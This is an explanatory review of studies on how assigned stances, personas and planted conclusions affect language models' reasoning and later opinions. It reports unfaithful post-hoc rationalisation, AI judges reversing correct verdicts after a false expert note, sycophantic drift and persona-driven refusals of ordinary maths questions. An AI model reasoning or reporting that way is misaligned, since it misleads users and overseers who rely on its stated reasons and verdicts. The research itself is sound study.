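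The results for slant are much less clear. By GPT-4o's labels, defence summaries favoured the defence by 1.2 percentage points and prosecution summaries favoured it by 0.1. By DeepSeek's labels, the figures were 4.1 and 1.9. The difference between the two roles is in the expected direction but tiny, and summaries with no role favoured the defence by more than either (4.7 and 4.8 points). The roles differed more in their coverage of the court's reasoning. Summaries for every role included more of the reasoning that hurt the defence than of the reasoning that helped it, but the gap was only 2.5 to 3.6 points in defence summaries, compared with 9.3 to 10.5 points in prosecution summaries.

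The human raters saw a far sharper contrast. They judged all of o1's defence summaries to be favourable to the defence, and fewer than 20 per cent of its prosecution summaries. These results come from five criminal cases, and the question had only two answers, so a balanced summary would count as not favourable. Still, the raters may have noticed something that the count of facts does not measure. A lawyer's summary can mention a damaging fact in passing, place it late or rebut it immediately, and the fact still counts as included.

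The study measured a change in which facts the model selected, but the prompts explain much of it. The judge's prompt began by asking for a summary of the facts. The defence lawyer's prompt asked for arguments that support the client, then facts that substantiate them, then answers to likely counterarguments, so a model that leaves out other facts is following its instructions. The prosecutor's prompt, in line with Swiss law, told the model to consider facts on both sides, and those summaries had the most even selection of facts. The risk is that someone later reads the defence summary without knowing which role the model had.

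### Is this motivated reasoning?

Cho and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning. In psychology, the term means someone's goal affects how they process information. A person with an accuracy goal tries to reach a correct belief, while a person with a directional goal tries to reach a particular conclusion, such as the one their party supports. Someone with a directional goal may remember favorable evidence more easily, or judge a weak argument to be strong because it supports the conclusion they want.

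Motivated reasoning is different from advocacy. A lawyer can leave out a fact because they understand how damaging it is, whereas someone engaged in motivated reasoning is more likely to think the fact isn't so damaging. Both might write the same summary, so to tell which has happened in a model, one would also have to ask for its own assessment of the evidence or look at how a fixed conclusion shapes its chain of thought.

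In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cues that produce motivated reasoning in people have the same effect on models. They repeated four political studies, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. In one original study, people read about an American energy law and said how much they supported it. Some learned where the parties stood and that they would later have to justify their own party affiliation, which pushed them towards their party's position. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion, which encouraged accuracy. The models received the same texts and questions, and were not given an identity in the main experiment.

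The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare how people's and models' answers varied across conditions. Tau is 1 if people and a model rank the conditions in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. A few positive values were statistically significant, but none was strong, and no model followed the human pattern consistently. The models' opinions were also less closely related to their own ratings of the arguments than people's were.

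The researchers dropped a model from a study if more than 10 per cent of its answers were missing in any condition. Only three of the ten models passed this test in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in none. The results therefore describe the models that were willing to give political opinions, and those models may not be typical.

A simpler reason to expect a weak result is that the cue about party affiliation works on people because they belong to a party, while a model with no assigned identity has no party to be loyal to. The prompt also didn't specify which conclusion the model should prefer. The replication is good evidence that models do not pick up human political motives from such cues alone, but it is much weaker evidence about models explicitly instructed to defend one side.

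### Personas that assign an identity

A persona assigns a model an identity but not a conclusion. In 2023, personas often affected models' answers even where they should have made no difference, such as on a chemistry question put to a model told "You are a lifelong Republican." In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and ethics.

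The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 had the largest losses. It scored on average at least 35 per cent lower when playing a physically disabled person or a religious person than when playing simply "a human". The drop is relative, so a score of 60 per cent would fall to 39 per cent or less. The religious persona scored 69 per cent lower on college chemistry. Part of the loss came from refusals, such as responses saying that a physically disabled person could not do mathematics. Refusals made up 58 per cent of the physically disabled persona's errors.

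With political personas, by contrast, refusals made up less than 11 per cent of the model's errors, so most of the errors were wrong answers. The model scored 27 per cent lower on moral scenarios as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter. On college mathematics, the gap was 39 per cent even among questions the model attempted in both roles.

None of these personas had a conclusion to defend, so advocacy cannot explain the errors, but imitation can. One of the three prompts told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the model seems to have inferred those abilities from stereotypes. Telling it to avoid stereotypes had little effect. Giving the persona relevant expertise helped considerably, for instance by making it "a physically disabled historian" for history questions.

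The study shows that an irrelevant identity can damage accuracy, but not how much damage to expect from a model released in 2026, because the models it tested are three years old and the effect varied widely even among them. With GPT-4-Turbo, the newest and most capable of the four, 42 per cent of the personas did significantly worse on at least one set of questions, compared with 80 per cent for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. But the figure rose to 100 per cent for the version of ChatGPT-3.5 released that November. On some sets, GPT-4-Turbo still scored 15 per cent lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

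More recent work disagrees about whether political personas lead models to show human-like motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, which reported that models did so when given personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender. But in the study about fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles, and the answers changed but still did not match the human pattern. That test measured how far the models supported a technology. Because there is no correct level of support, even a perfect match would not have shown that the personas made the models less accurate.

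## What happens to reasoning when the conclusion comes first?

A model with an assigned stance has its conclusion before it starts to argue, whereas a model working through a question usually reaches its conclusion after reasoning. The order matters because each token depends on the text before it. This is the most plausible account of how defending a side could damage reasoning. Researchers have evidence for most parts of this account, but they gathered it by planting answers, altering a model's internal state, or studying models that had settled on an answer on their own. Hardly any of them told a model to defend a conclusion.

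### How a stated conclusion shapes the text after it

A model given a question Q can write its reasoning R before or after its answer A. If it reasons first, the probability of a particular R and A is P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R), where the bar means "given". If it answers first, the probability is P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A). In the second case the answer is already in the context, so it affects every word of the reasoning, and the reasoning cannot improve it. With an assigned stance, somebody else has chosen A and the model produces only the reasoning, with probability P(R | Q, A).

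To use invented numbers, suppose a model is discussing whether a town should close its high street to cars. If no conclusion has been stated, its next sentence might have a 40 per cent chance of supporting closure, a 40 per cent chance of opposing it, and a 20 per cent chance of asking what happened in other towns. If the text instead begins with "The town should close its high street to cars", the chance of a supporting sentence might rise to 75 per cent, because support usually follows a claim in the text that models learn from. If it stayed at 75 per cent, the chance of five supporting sentences in a row would rise from about 1 per cent to 24 per cent. In practice, each supporting sentence also joins the context and makes the next one more likely.

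Stating the conclusion first makes a language model less likely to write sentences that raise another answer and take it seriously, which it needs to do to search among alternatives. The resulting text may contain nothing false, but it is less likely to include the consideration that would have changed the answer.

A model can still change its position. It can write "wait, that is wrong" at any point, and reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they reply, often do.

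*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of order with a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The paper studied STAR, a prompt format that makes a model describe the situation and the task before it recommends an action. STAR lost its benefit when the prompt forced the model to give its conclusion first. The account predicts this result, but a single puzzle is weak evidence.

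### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

A conclusion can also come first without appearing in the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted models' final answers from their activations, the numbers a model computes internally, before the models had written any reasoning. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question: spotting anachronisms, checking simple logical deductions, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and deciding whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

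The researchers used a difference-of-means probe. For 500 practice questions in each task, they recorded the model's state, a long list of numbers, at the last token before the reasoning began. They grouped these lists by the answer the model eventually gave, then subtracted the average "no" list from the average "yes" list. This gives a direction that points from "no" to "yes", and the probe scores a new question by how closely the model's state lines up with it.

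With lists of only two numbers, a "yes" average of (3, 1) and a "no" average of (1, 2) give a direction of (2, −1), the first minus the second. A state of (4, 0) points roughly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, which suggests "yes". A state of (0, 3) has a similarity of −0.45, which suggests "no".

Cox and his co-authors scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which would be 0.5 for a useless probe. The score was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social questions, but ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. So these models seem to settle the answer in advance mainly when they can find it without the reasoning, and in those cases a post-hoc rationalisation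 does little harm as long as the early answer is right.

Flawed reasoning could still change a model's early answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, models changed at most 20 per cent of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake, models changed 52 to 78 per cent of their answers on anachronisms and 10 to 54 per cent on the other tasks. A model assigned to argue against its own answer writes this sort of contrary text itself.

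Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences answers or only predicts them. They added a multiple of it to the model's state at every token after the prompt, using questions the model had answered correctly and pushing towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Random pushes flipped up to about half the answers, as expected from a model reduced to guessing, but pushes along the probe's direction flipped more for every model and task.

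GPT-5-mini then checked the reasoning behind the flipped answers for false premises and for conclusions that did not follow. The table shows its verdicts on a random sample of 200.

| Fault in the reasoning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows | The model claims that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so accepts a sentence in which he shoots a free throw | 47 |
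| True premises, conclusion does not follow | The model notes that limes are the cheapest fruit, then calls the statement that they are cheapest implausible | 40 |
| Both faults | The model misdescribes two clues about the order of three birds, then rejects a statement that the clues support | 108 |
| Neither | | 5 |

GPT-5-mini must have mislabelled the last five, since sound reasoning would not have reached a wrong answer. On a second pass, it gave the same label in 81.5 per cent of cases.

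The first kind looks most like motivated reasoning, because the text stays coherent and the model supplies exactly the false fact needed to support its conclusion. In the second kind, the written reasoning plays no part in the error. But the steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly in some of those 40 cases. Stronger steering produced more cases with both faults, which suggests that some of the 108 cases reflect damage to the model more than bias.

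These are also frequencies among errors that the researchers forced on small models, so they don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model the researchers tried, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did.

### Early steps that later ones rarely undo

Even reasoning models, which ought to be the best at recovering from a bad start, can have trouble doing so. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 60 competition mathematics questions to two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled 64 chains of thought per question. They treated everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively" as its first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the 7-billion-parameter model's final answer was on average 40 per cent less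 accurate than when it was right. Question difficulty explains some of the gap, since harder questions lead to more wrong answers at both stages, but a drop of 33 per cent remained even among the easiest questions.

A second experiment addresses that objection by changing the first step directly. Liao and colleagues took a correct solution that the model had written, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's thinking. In the altered version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They left the surrounding argument unchanged, so the model could have noticed the mismatch. Accuracy still fell from 94.8 to 28.5 per cent in one model and from 71.4 to 37.0 per cent in the other. Both models evidently did little checking, although a model has some reason to trust what looks like its own finished work.

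The effect was much smaller on a benchmark of 53 questions, each paired with a mistaken first step. Seven of eight models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they saw the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. These cases were not easy, because the researchers had kept only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover. A wrong number in an otherwise complete solution may be harder for a model to overcome than a poor approach. Size may also help, but the evidence for that comes from a single large model.

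*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) retested the car wash question on Qwen3-8B in 210 runs under five system prompts. The model's first recommendation was to walk in 194 runs and to drive, the correct answer, in 10. It recommended neither in the other 6. Half the runs let the model think first, with a budget of 4,096 tokens. It answered correctly in 9 of those 105 runs, compared with 1 of the 105 without thinking. Telling the model that the car was parked in the user's driveway did not help. Two of the five prompts required the STAR format. With one of them, all 42 runs were wrong, perhaps because the format requires the model to fill in an action. With the other, which also described the user, 3 of the 20 sampled runs with thinking did not recommend walking.

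Those 210 runs used one question and one model, so they show only that Qwen3-8B fails this question very reliably. They don't show that committing to an answer early causes the failure. The model may interpret the question as being about exercise and short distances, in which case it would get it wrong whether it wrote the answer or the reasoning first. Jo tried to score whether each answer came before its reasoning, but dropped the scoring method because it was too inaccurate.

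The evidence from inside the model is suggestive at best. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen's state just before the recommendation. The second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 in which Qwen then answered "drive", but in only 17 per cent of readings on unrelated text. If these readings are right, the few correct answers came from reasoning that overrode an initial leaning towards "walk". However, the second model's success depended heavily on how its question was worded. Even after Qwen had begun to write "walk", one wording recovered the answer in 2 of 16 runs and another in 11.

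### Reasoning that serves a prior answer

A model's prior answer can also bias its reasoning when nobody has planted an answer or steered the model. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions without letting them reason. They treated the probabilities each model gave the options as its prior belief, and measured the strength of that belief by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by the logarithm of the number of options. This is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability, so a lower value means a stronger belief. Four options at 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give a value of about 0.12.

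When Mistral 7B strongly favored one answer to a commonsense question from the start, its reasoning was shorter, with a larger share supporting the chosen answer and a smaller share explaining why the alternatives failed. The reasoning also ended at the model's original answer more often. This is the narrowed search that the account predicts, but easy questions would produce the same pattern, because there is little need to rule out alternatives when the answer is obvious.

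In a better test, Wan and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning for an answer the reader had not favoured. On commonsense questions, Mistral accepted that answer 83 per cent of the time when its own belief was weak and 51 per cent when it was strong. For OLMo 2 the figures were 78 and 50 per cent. The test measured whether the models agreed with the reasoning, not whether they were correct, so some of the resistance may have been justified. When a model is assigned a stance, a strong prior answer may bias what it writes for its own side, but may also help it resist a brief for the other. The older debaters that kept admitting their assigned answer was wrong fit the second possibility.

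Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation using ordinary questions without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that make the same comparison in opposite directions, so answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. One pair asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. In the example the researchers reproduce, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

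The researchers counted a pair of questions as rationalisation only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" overall, and its errors went the same way. Among the 15 models tested, all now old, the rate ran from 0.04 per cent of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the better models were at the low end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a larger thinking budget, finding reasons for a "yes" or a "no" where, with the smaller budget, it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no training to please users, rationalised more often than its chat-trained successor (3.25 against 2.09 per cent of pairs), so sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation.

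Arcuschin and colleagues caution that a model's answer may follow from its facts, rather than the reverse, because different wording may lead the model to recall different facts. That could explain many of the pairs in which a model changed its facts, for instance by giving one film two release dates. In the median model, about half the pairs showed only this kind of change. In a further 18 per cent, the model used the same facts both times but switched its argument, which is much harder to attribute to recall.

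### Judges that gather their own evidence

All these models reasoned from memory or from the question. A model that can look things up might be less swayed by a conclusion it is given, because it can keep gathering evidence afterwards. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four judge models that had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could query databases, open files and, for some tasks, run code. Each judged every case three times without a note and three times with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's own majority verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right.

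| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without → with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% → 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% → 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% → 75.1% |

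The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it. Some verdicts would have changed on a rerun anyway, and taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this variation but does not eliminate it.

A panel of three models sorted the harmful changes into three groups. Some judges stopped looking once they found something that agreed with the note. In one case, a judge without the note made 30 tool calls and found that the agent had analysed 12 invented employees instead of the roughly 240,000 with current salaries in the database. When told that the work was complete, the same judge made 11 calls and never looked at the real tables. Other judges invented a task requirement. In the largest group for both Claude models (67 per cent of harmful changes for Sonnet and 75 per cent for Opus), the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed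 it. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database but still failed the work, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

That last case is poor evidence that a prior conclusion corrupts reasoning. The judge described the facts correctly and said they pointed to success, but gave more weight to an expert it couldn't question. This may be too much deference, but it isn't rationalisation. Brown and colleagues also include in this group cases that come closer to rationalisation, where the judge kept the same facts but read them more harshly. For example, an answer had called a Chinese fiddle in a museum a *huqin*, while the museum's label said *erhu*, a member of the huqin family. The judge considered this good enough without the note, but called the answer factually incorrect with it.

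The note helped when the judge had been wrong. In 33 per cent of the corrections, it prompted a decisive check that the judge had skipped the first time. In another 38 per cent the judge reconsidered evidence it already had, and in 29 per cent it simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right. A conclusion supplied in advance can therefore lead a judge to search more widely as well as more narrowly, at least when its task is to find the truth. In a separate test with Sonnet, a warning not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18 to 5 per cent, but also cut corrections from 30 to 12 per cent.

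The wording of the note also mattered. In another test, Sonnet marked which of several types of error an agent had made. It marked 46 to 65 per cent of the types it had previously left blank when told in a note that the errors were present, but only 22 to 24 per cent when told that they had been flagged and needed checking.

### From planted answers to assigned sides

An assigned stance is more like the second note than the first, because it tells the model what to do and need not claim that the side is true. This is one reason to expect a smaller effect than Brown and colleagues found. Steering is even less like an assigned stance, because it changes the state from which a model answers, whereas a model told to argue that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still have Canberra as its own answer. The altered solutions in the mathematics experiment looked like the model's own work, while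 an assigned side appears in the prompt as someone else's request. Tests that plant answers under user pressure or put false arguments before a question also don't tell the model to defend a position.

Advocacy also differs from the tasks in these experiments, which all required the correct answer. Neglecting the alternatives therefore counted as a fault, though it is part of an advocate's job. The false premises and faulty inferences that steering produced would be faults in an advocate's argument too.

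The instruction closest to an assigned stance appears in Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles with prompts that gave the answer and asked the model to "produce plausible reasoning for this answer". Their aim was to test a measure of whether a chain of thought does any work:

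necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning, and p₀ is its probability without the reasoning. Necessity is 0.96 if p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.01, and it is 0 if the two are equal. Necessity fell during training, compared with a model that had not seen the answers, which is hardly surprising because the answer was in the prompt. Liu and colleagues revealed only correct answers and trained the model on sound reasoning, so their result shows that reasoning can be unnecessary without being bad. It does not show what the model would have written for a false answer.

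Telling a model to disregard a conclusion it has already seen may not restore ordinary reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that are given an answer and must reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Suppressing mention of the answer made the rationalisation worse, apparently because monitoring for a forbidden answer makes it more likely to appear in the text. Starting from an outline of the steps, with the answer's content removed, worked better.

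The basic mechanism is the safest finding to apply to assigned stances, because it requires only that the conclusion be in the context. It gives good reason to expect one-sided text from a model defending a set position. It is plausible that the model will also invent premises when it runs out of true ones, but so far this is an inference from steered models and misled judges.

A direct test would use questions with known answers and first record how each model answers them on its own over several attempts. The same model would then write about each question under three instructions: explain the issue neutrally, consider a conclusion someone else has proposed, or defend that conclusion without conceding. Half the conclusions would be true and half false. The texts would be of equal length and make similar numbers of claims. Checkers who did not know which instruction the model had received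 would look for false premises, steps that do not follow, and alternatives the text never raises.

Testing true conclusions matters as much as testing false ones. If reasoning faults increased only when the model defended a false conclusion, the weakness of the case could explain them, but if they also increased for true conclusions, the instruction to defend would be the more likely cause. To separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of having the conclusion first, researchers could add a condition in which the model reasons through the question before it learns its side. In open models, they could also use a probe to check whether assigning a side changes the answer they read from the model before it starts reasoning.

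## Does arguing a side change what the model says afterwards?

Arguing for an assigned side may affect how a model answers later questions. In the best-known test, reported in *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Russian president Vladimir Putin and then asked for its true opinion of him. Its ratings moved strongly towards the side it had just argued.

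### An essay about Putin

The experiment follows a procedure psychologists call induced compliance. Someone who opposes a policy agrees to write an essay in favour of it, and afterwards often likes the policy more. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their own opinion, and they ease the discomfort by changing the opinion. The theory predicts a larger change when people think they chose to write the essay, because following an order gives them an excuse.

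In their first study, Lehr and colleagues ran 150 conversations with ChatGPT in October 2024. GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Putin in 50 of them, a negative one in 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the other 50. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, including how good a leader he was and whether he had been good for Russia. The researchers introduced these questions as an unrelated task and added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". They always ran the three kinds of essay together, on the same account and day, because GPT-4o's ratings of Putin seemed to vary between accounts and days.

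The second study varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay across 900 conversations. In half, the researchers told it which essay to write, so its stance was assigned. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and the other kind would help them more. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the individual ratings.

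| Ratings compared | Told which essay to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay and after the control essay | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| After a negative essay and after the control essay | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| After a positive essay and after a negative one | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Most of the effect did not depend on choice. The gap between GPT-4o's average ratings after positive and negative essays was about three quarters as large when it was told which kind to write as when it could supposedly choose.

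These values are far above the d of 0.8 that psychologists usually call large, but d depends on how much individual ratings vary, and repeated runs of one model vary much less than a group of people does. The raw scores give a better idea of the size. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article about the study, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher, which are big changes on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

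The extra effect of choice was less even. It was large for positive essays (a d of 0.98 between choosing and following orders) but small for negative ones (0.25), and in GPT-4o's numerical ratings alone, the difference for negative essays was not statistically significant. Lehr and colleagues explain that offering a choice slightly raised GPT-4o's opinion of Putin whatever it wrote, which made the effect look larger for positive essays and smaller for negative ones. After they adjusted for this, choice had a significant effect in both directions. The effect also remained when they controlled for essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5, so it was not due to better essays.

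Lehr and colleagues were most struck by the effect of choice, because following an order should make no difference to a machine. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", though they do not claim that it is conscious. This conclusion relies on choice having the same effect in people, and a large replication casts doubt on that. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories in 19 countries had 4,898 people write either a neutral essay or an essay against their own view, the latter with high or low choice. Those who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay, but the amount of choice made no significant difference.

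GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people in psychology textbooks than like those 4,898 participants, possibly because the textbooks, or writing based on them, are in its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives an example with another famous experiment, in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. Lehr and colleagues presented their task as a request for essays, so it is only a guess that GPT-4o was reproducing something it had read.

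### The essay is still in the context

A simpler explanation is that the essay was still in the context when GPT-4o rated Putin. Praise in the context makes more praise likely, just as a stated conclusion makes supporting sentences likely. Telling the model to ignore the essay does not remove it. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, particularly when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write, a condition in which they would expect little change in people. But they argue that it cannot explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o was given a choice.

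Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested the simpler explanation by repeating the first study three times. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message contained a finished one. They ran the study on the ChatGPT website, then through the API, and then with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. All three times, ratings moved toward the essay's position, whether or not the model had written it. They also point out that small changes in a prompt's wording often have large and puzzling effects on a model, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is any different. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues replied that they had never attributed feelings to the model, and that their new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

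The repeats show that a model's ratings can shift even when it has written nothing, though writing may still add to the shift. They did not test the effect of choice, because they reused the first study's prompts, which always offered one.

Neither group ruled out sycophancy. A user who requests or pastes in an essay praising Putin may seem to like him. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" partly to prevent sycophancy, but a model may still fit its ratings to the user's apparent view. To test whether the essay itself shifts the ratings, researchers could delete it before asking for them and leave the request in place. If the ratings still shifted, the essay could not be the cause.

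### When an opponent argues back

A model in a debate reads arguments against its side as well as writing its own, and the opponent's arguments can have the stronger effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, then asked the question again with the task still in the context. In one task, two models from different developers took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to help with a risky request, and each tried to convince the other. Afterwards GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 44.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B about 25 per cent.

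Unlike GPT-4o, these models were probably not moving towards the side they had argued. The researchers chose questions on which models from different developers often disagree, so each debater was probably defending its own view, and a changed answer would mean that it had adopted its opponent's. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points towards the view it had first rejected. If it was defending its own view, arguing for a side did not stop it from changing its opinion when an opponent answered back.

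When one model did all the persuading and relied on facts, GPT-5 changed its answer even more often, 72.7 per cent of the time. Each figure compares an answer before the task with one after it, so it includes some changes that would have happened anyway. But GPT-5 seems fairly stable when nobody is trying to persuade it. After a web research task, it changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers to a set of political questions. In Qian's debates, where the models weren't told to persuade each other, more than nine in ten answers also stayed the same.

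Geng and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks in which each possible action implied an opinion, as choosing a vegan restaurant might. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its action 40.0 per cent of the time but its stated answer only 24.9 per cent of the time, so a model may act differently even when its answer stays the same. During persuasion, the models' stated opinions shifted early, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

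### Reading without arguing

Reading alone can change a model's answers, so a shift after an assigned argument does not show that arguing caused it. In another part of their study, Geng and colleagues had models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answer 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers, and the other five models changed 6.7 to 18.4 per cent, generally towards the politics of the text. To test whether the models were responding to particular facts, the researchers then blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. This had no consistent effect, which suggests that the general slant of the text mattered too, though similarity in meaning is a rough way to find the relevant facts.

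In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had two copies of a model debate assigned sides of a statement, usually a political one. A third copy rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. They tested eight models, some in several languages, for a total of 14 combinations. The average shift ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points, and in 11 of the 14 combinations it was larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers. So reading a debate can change a model's rating even when both sides are presented and the model has argued for neither. The shift was larger in nine of the 14 combinations when the copy defending the reader's original opinion was told to argue badly. These models are old now, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

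Even very short one-sided arguments can change a model's answers. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. Depending on the model and the form of the question, between 0 and 63 per cent of the answers changed from opposed or neutral to in agreement.

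Half the tests included a claim in the prompt that the model had already agreed with each argument. This claim had no consistent effect. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised the share of converted answers from 37 to 53 per cent when the model had to reply "I agree" or "I disagree", but lowered the share from 47 to 7 per cent when the model had to reply "yes" or "no".

Cisneros-Velarde also replaced the arguments with ones about other questions. Agreement usually fell, so the models were mostly responding to the arguments' content. Gemma 3 4B was an exception when it was told that it had agreed with every argument and was asked the question directly. In that case, arguments about a different question of the same kind produced just as much agreement.

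### The same argument in a new conversation

A new conversation contains none of the old text unless somebody brings it back, for instance by pasting in a brief the model wrote last week. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model responds to its own earlier argument. The researchers first told a model to defend a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, arguing against every other option and avoiding words such as "however" and "but". In a fresh session, the same model answered the question without seeing the argument. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again.

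The study used seven models and 2,052 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. One version of the prompt named no author for the argument, and the other attributed it to the model.

| Model | Refused to write the argument | Flip rate, no author named | Flip rate, told it was the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
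| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.0% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.6% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Being willing to argue for a wrong answer is different from being easy to mislead. GPT-5.1 almost never refused to write the argument but kept most of its correct answers, while Llama 3.1 8B refused most often and kept almost none.

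Across the models and both versions, the flip rate was 20.9 per cent in elementary mathematics but 80.8 per cent in moral disputes. It is often easier to make a plausible case against the official answer to a moral question than against a sum the model can check. Models were also more likely to give up an answer they had hedged at first.

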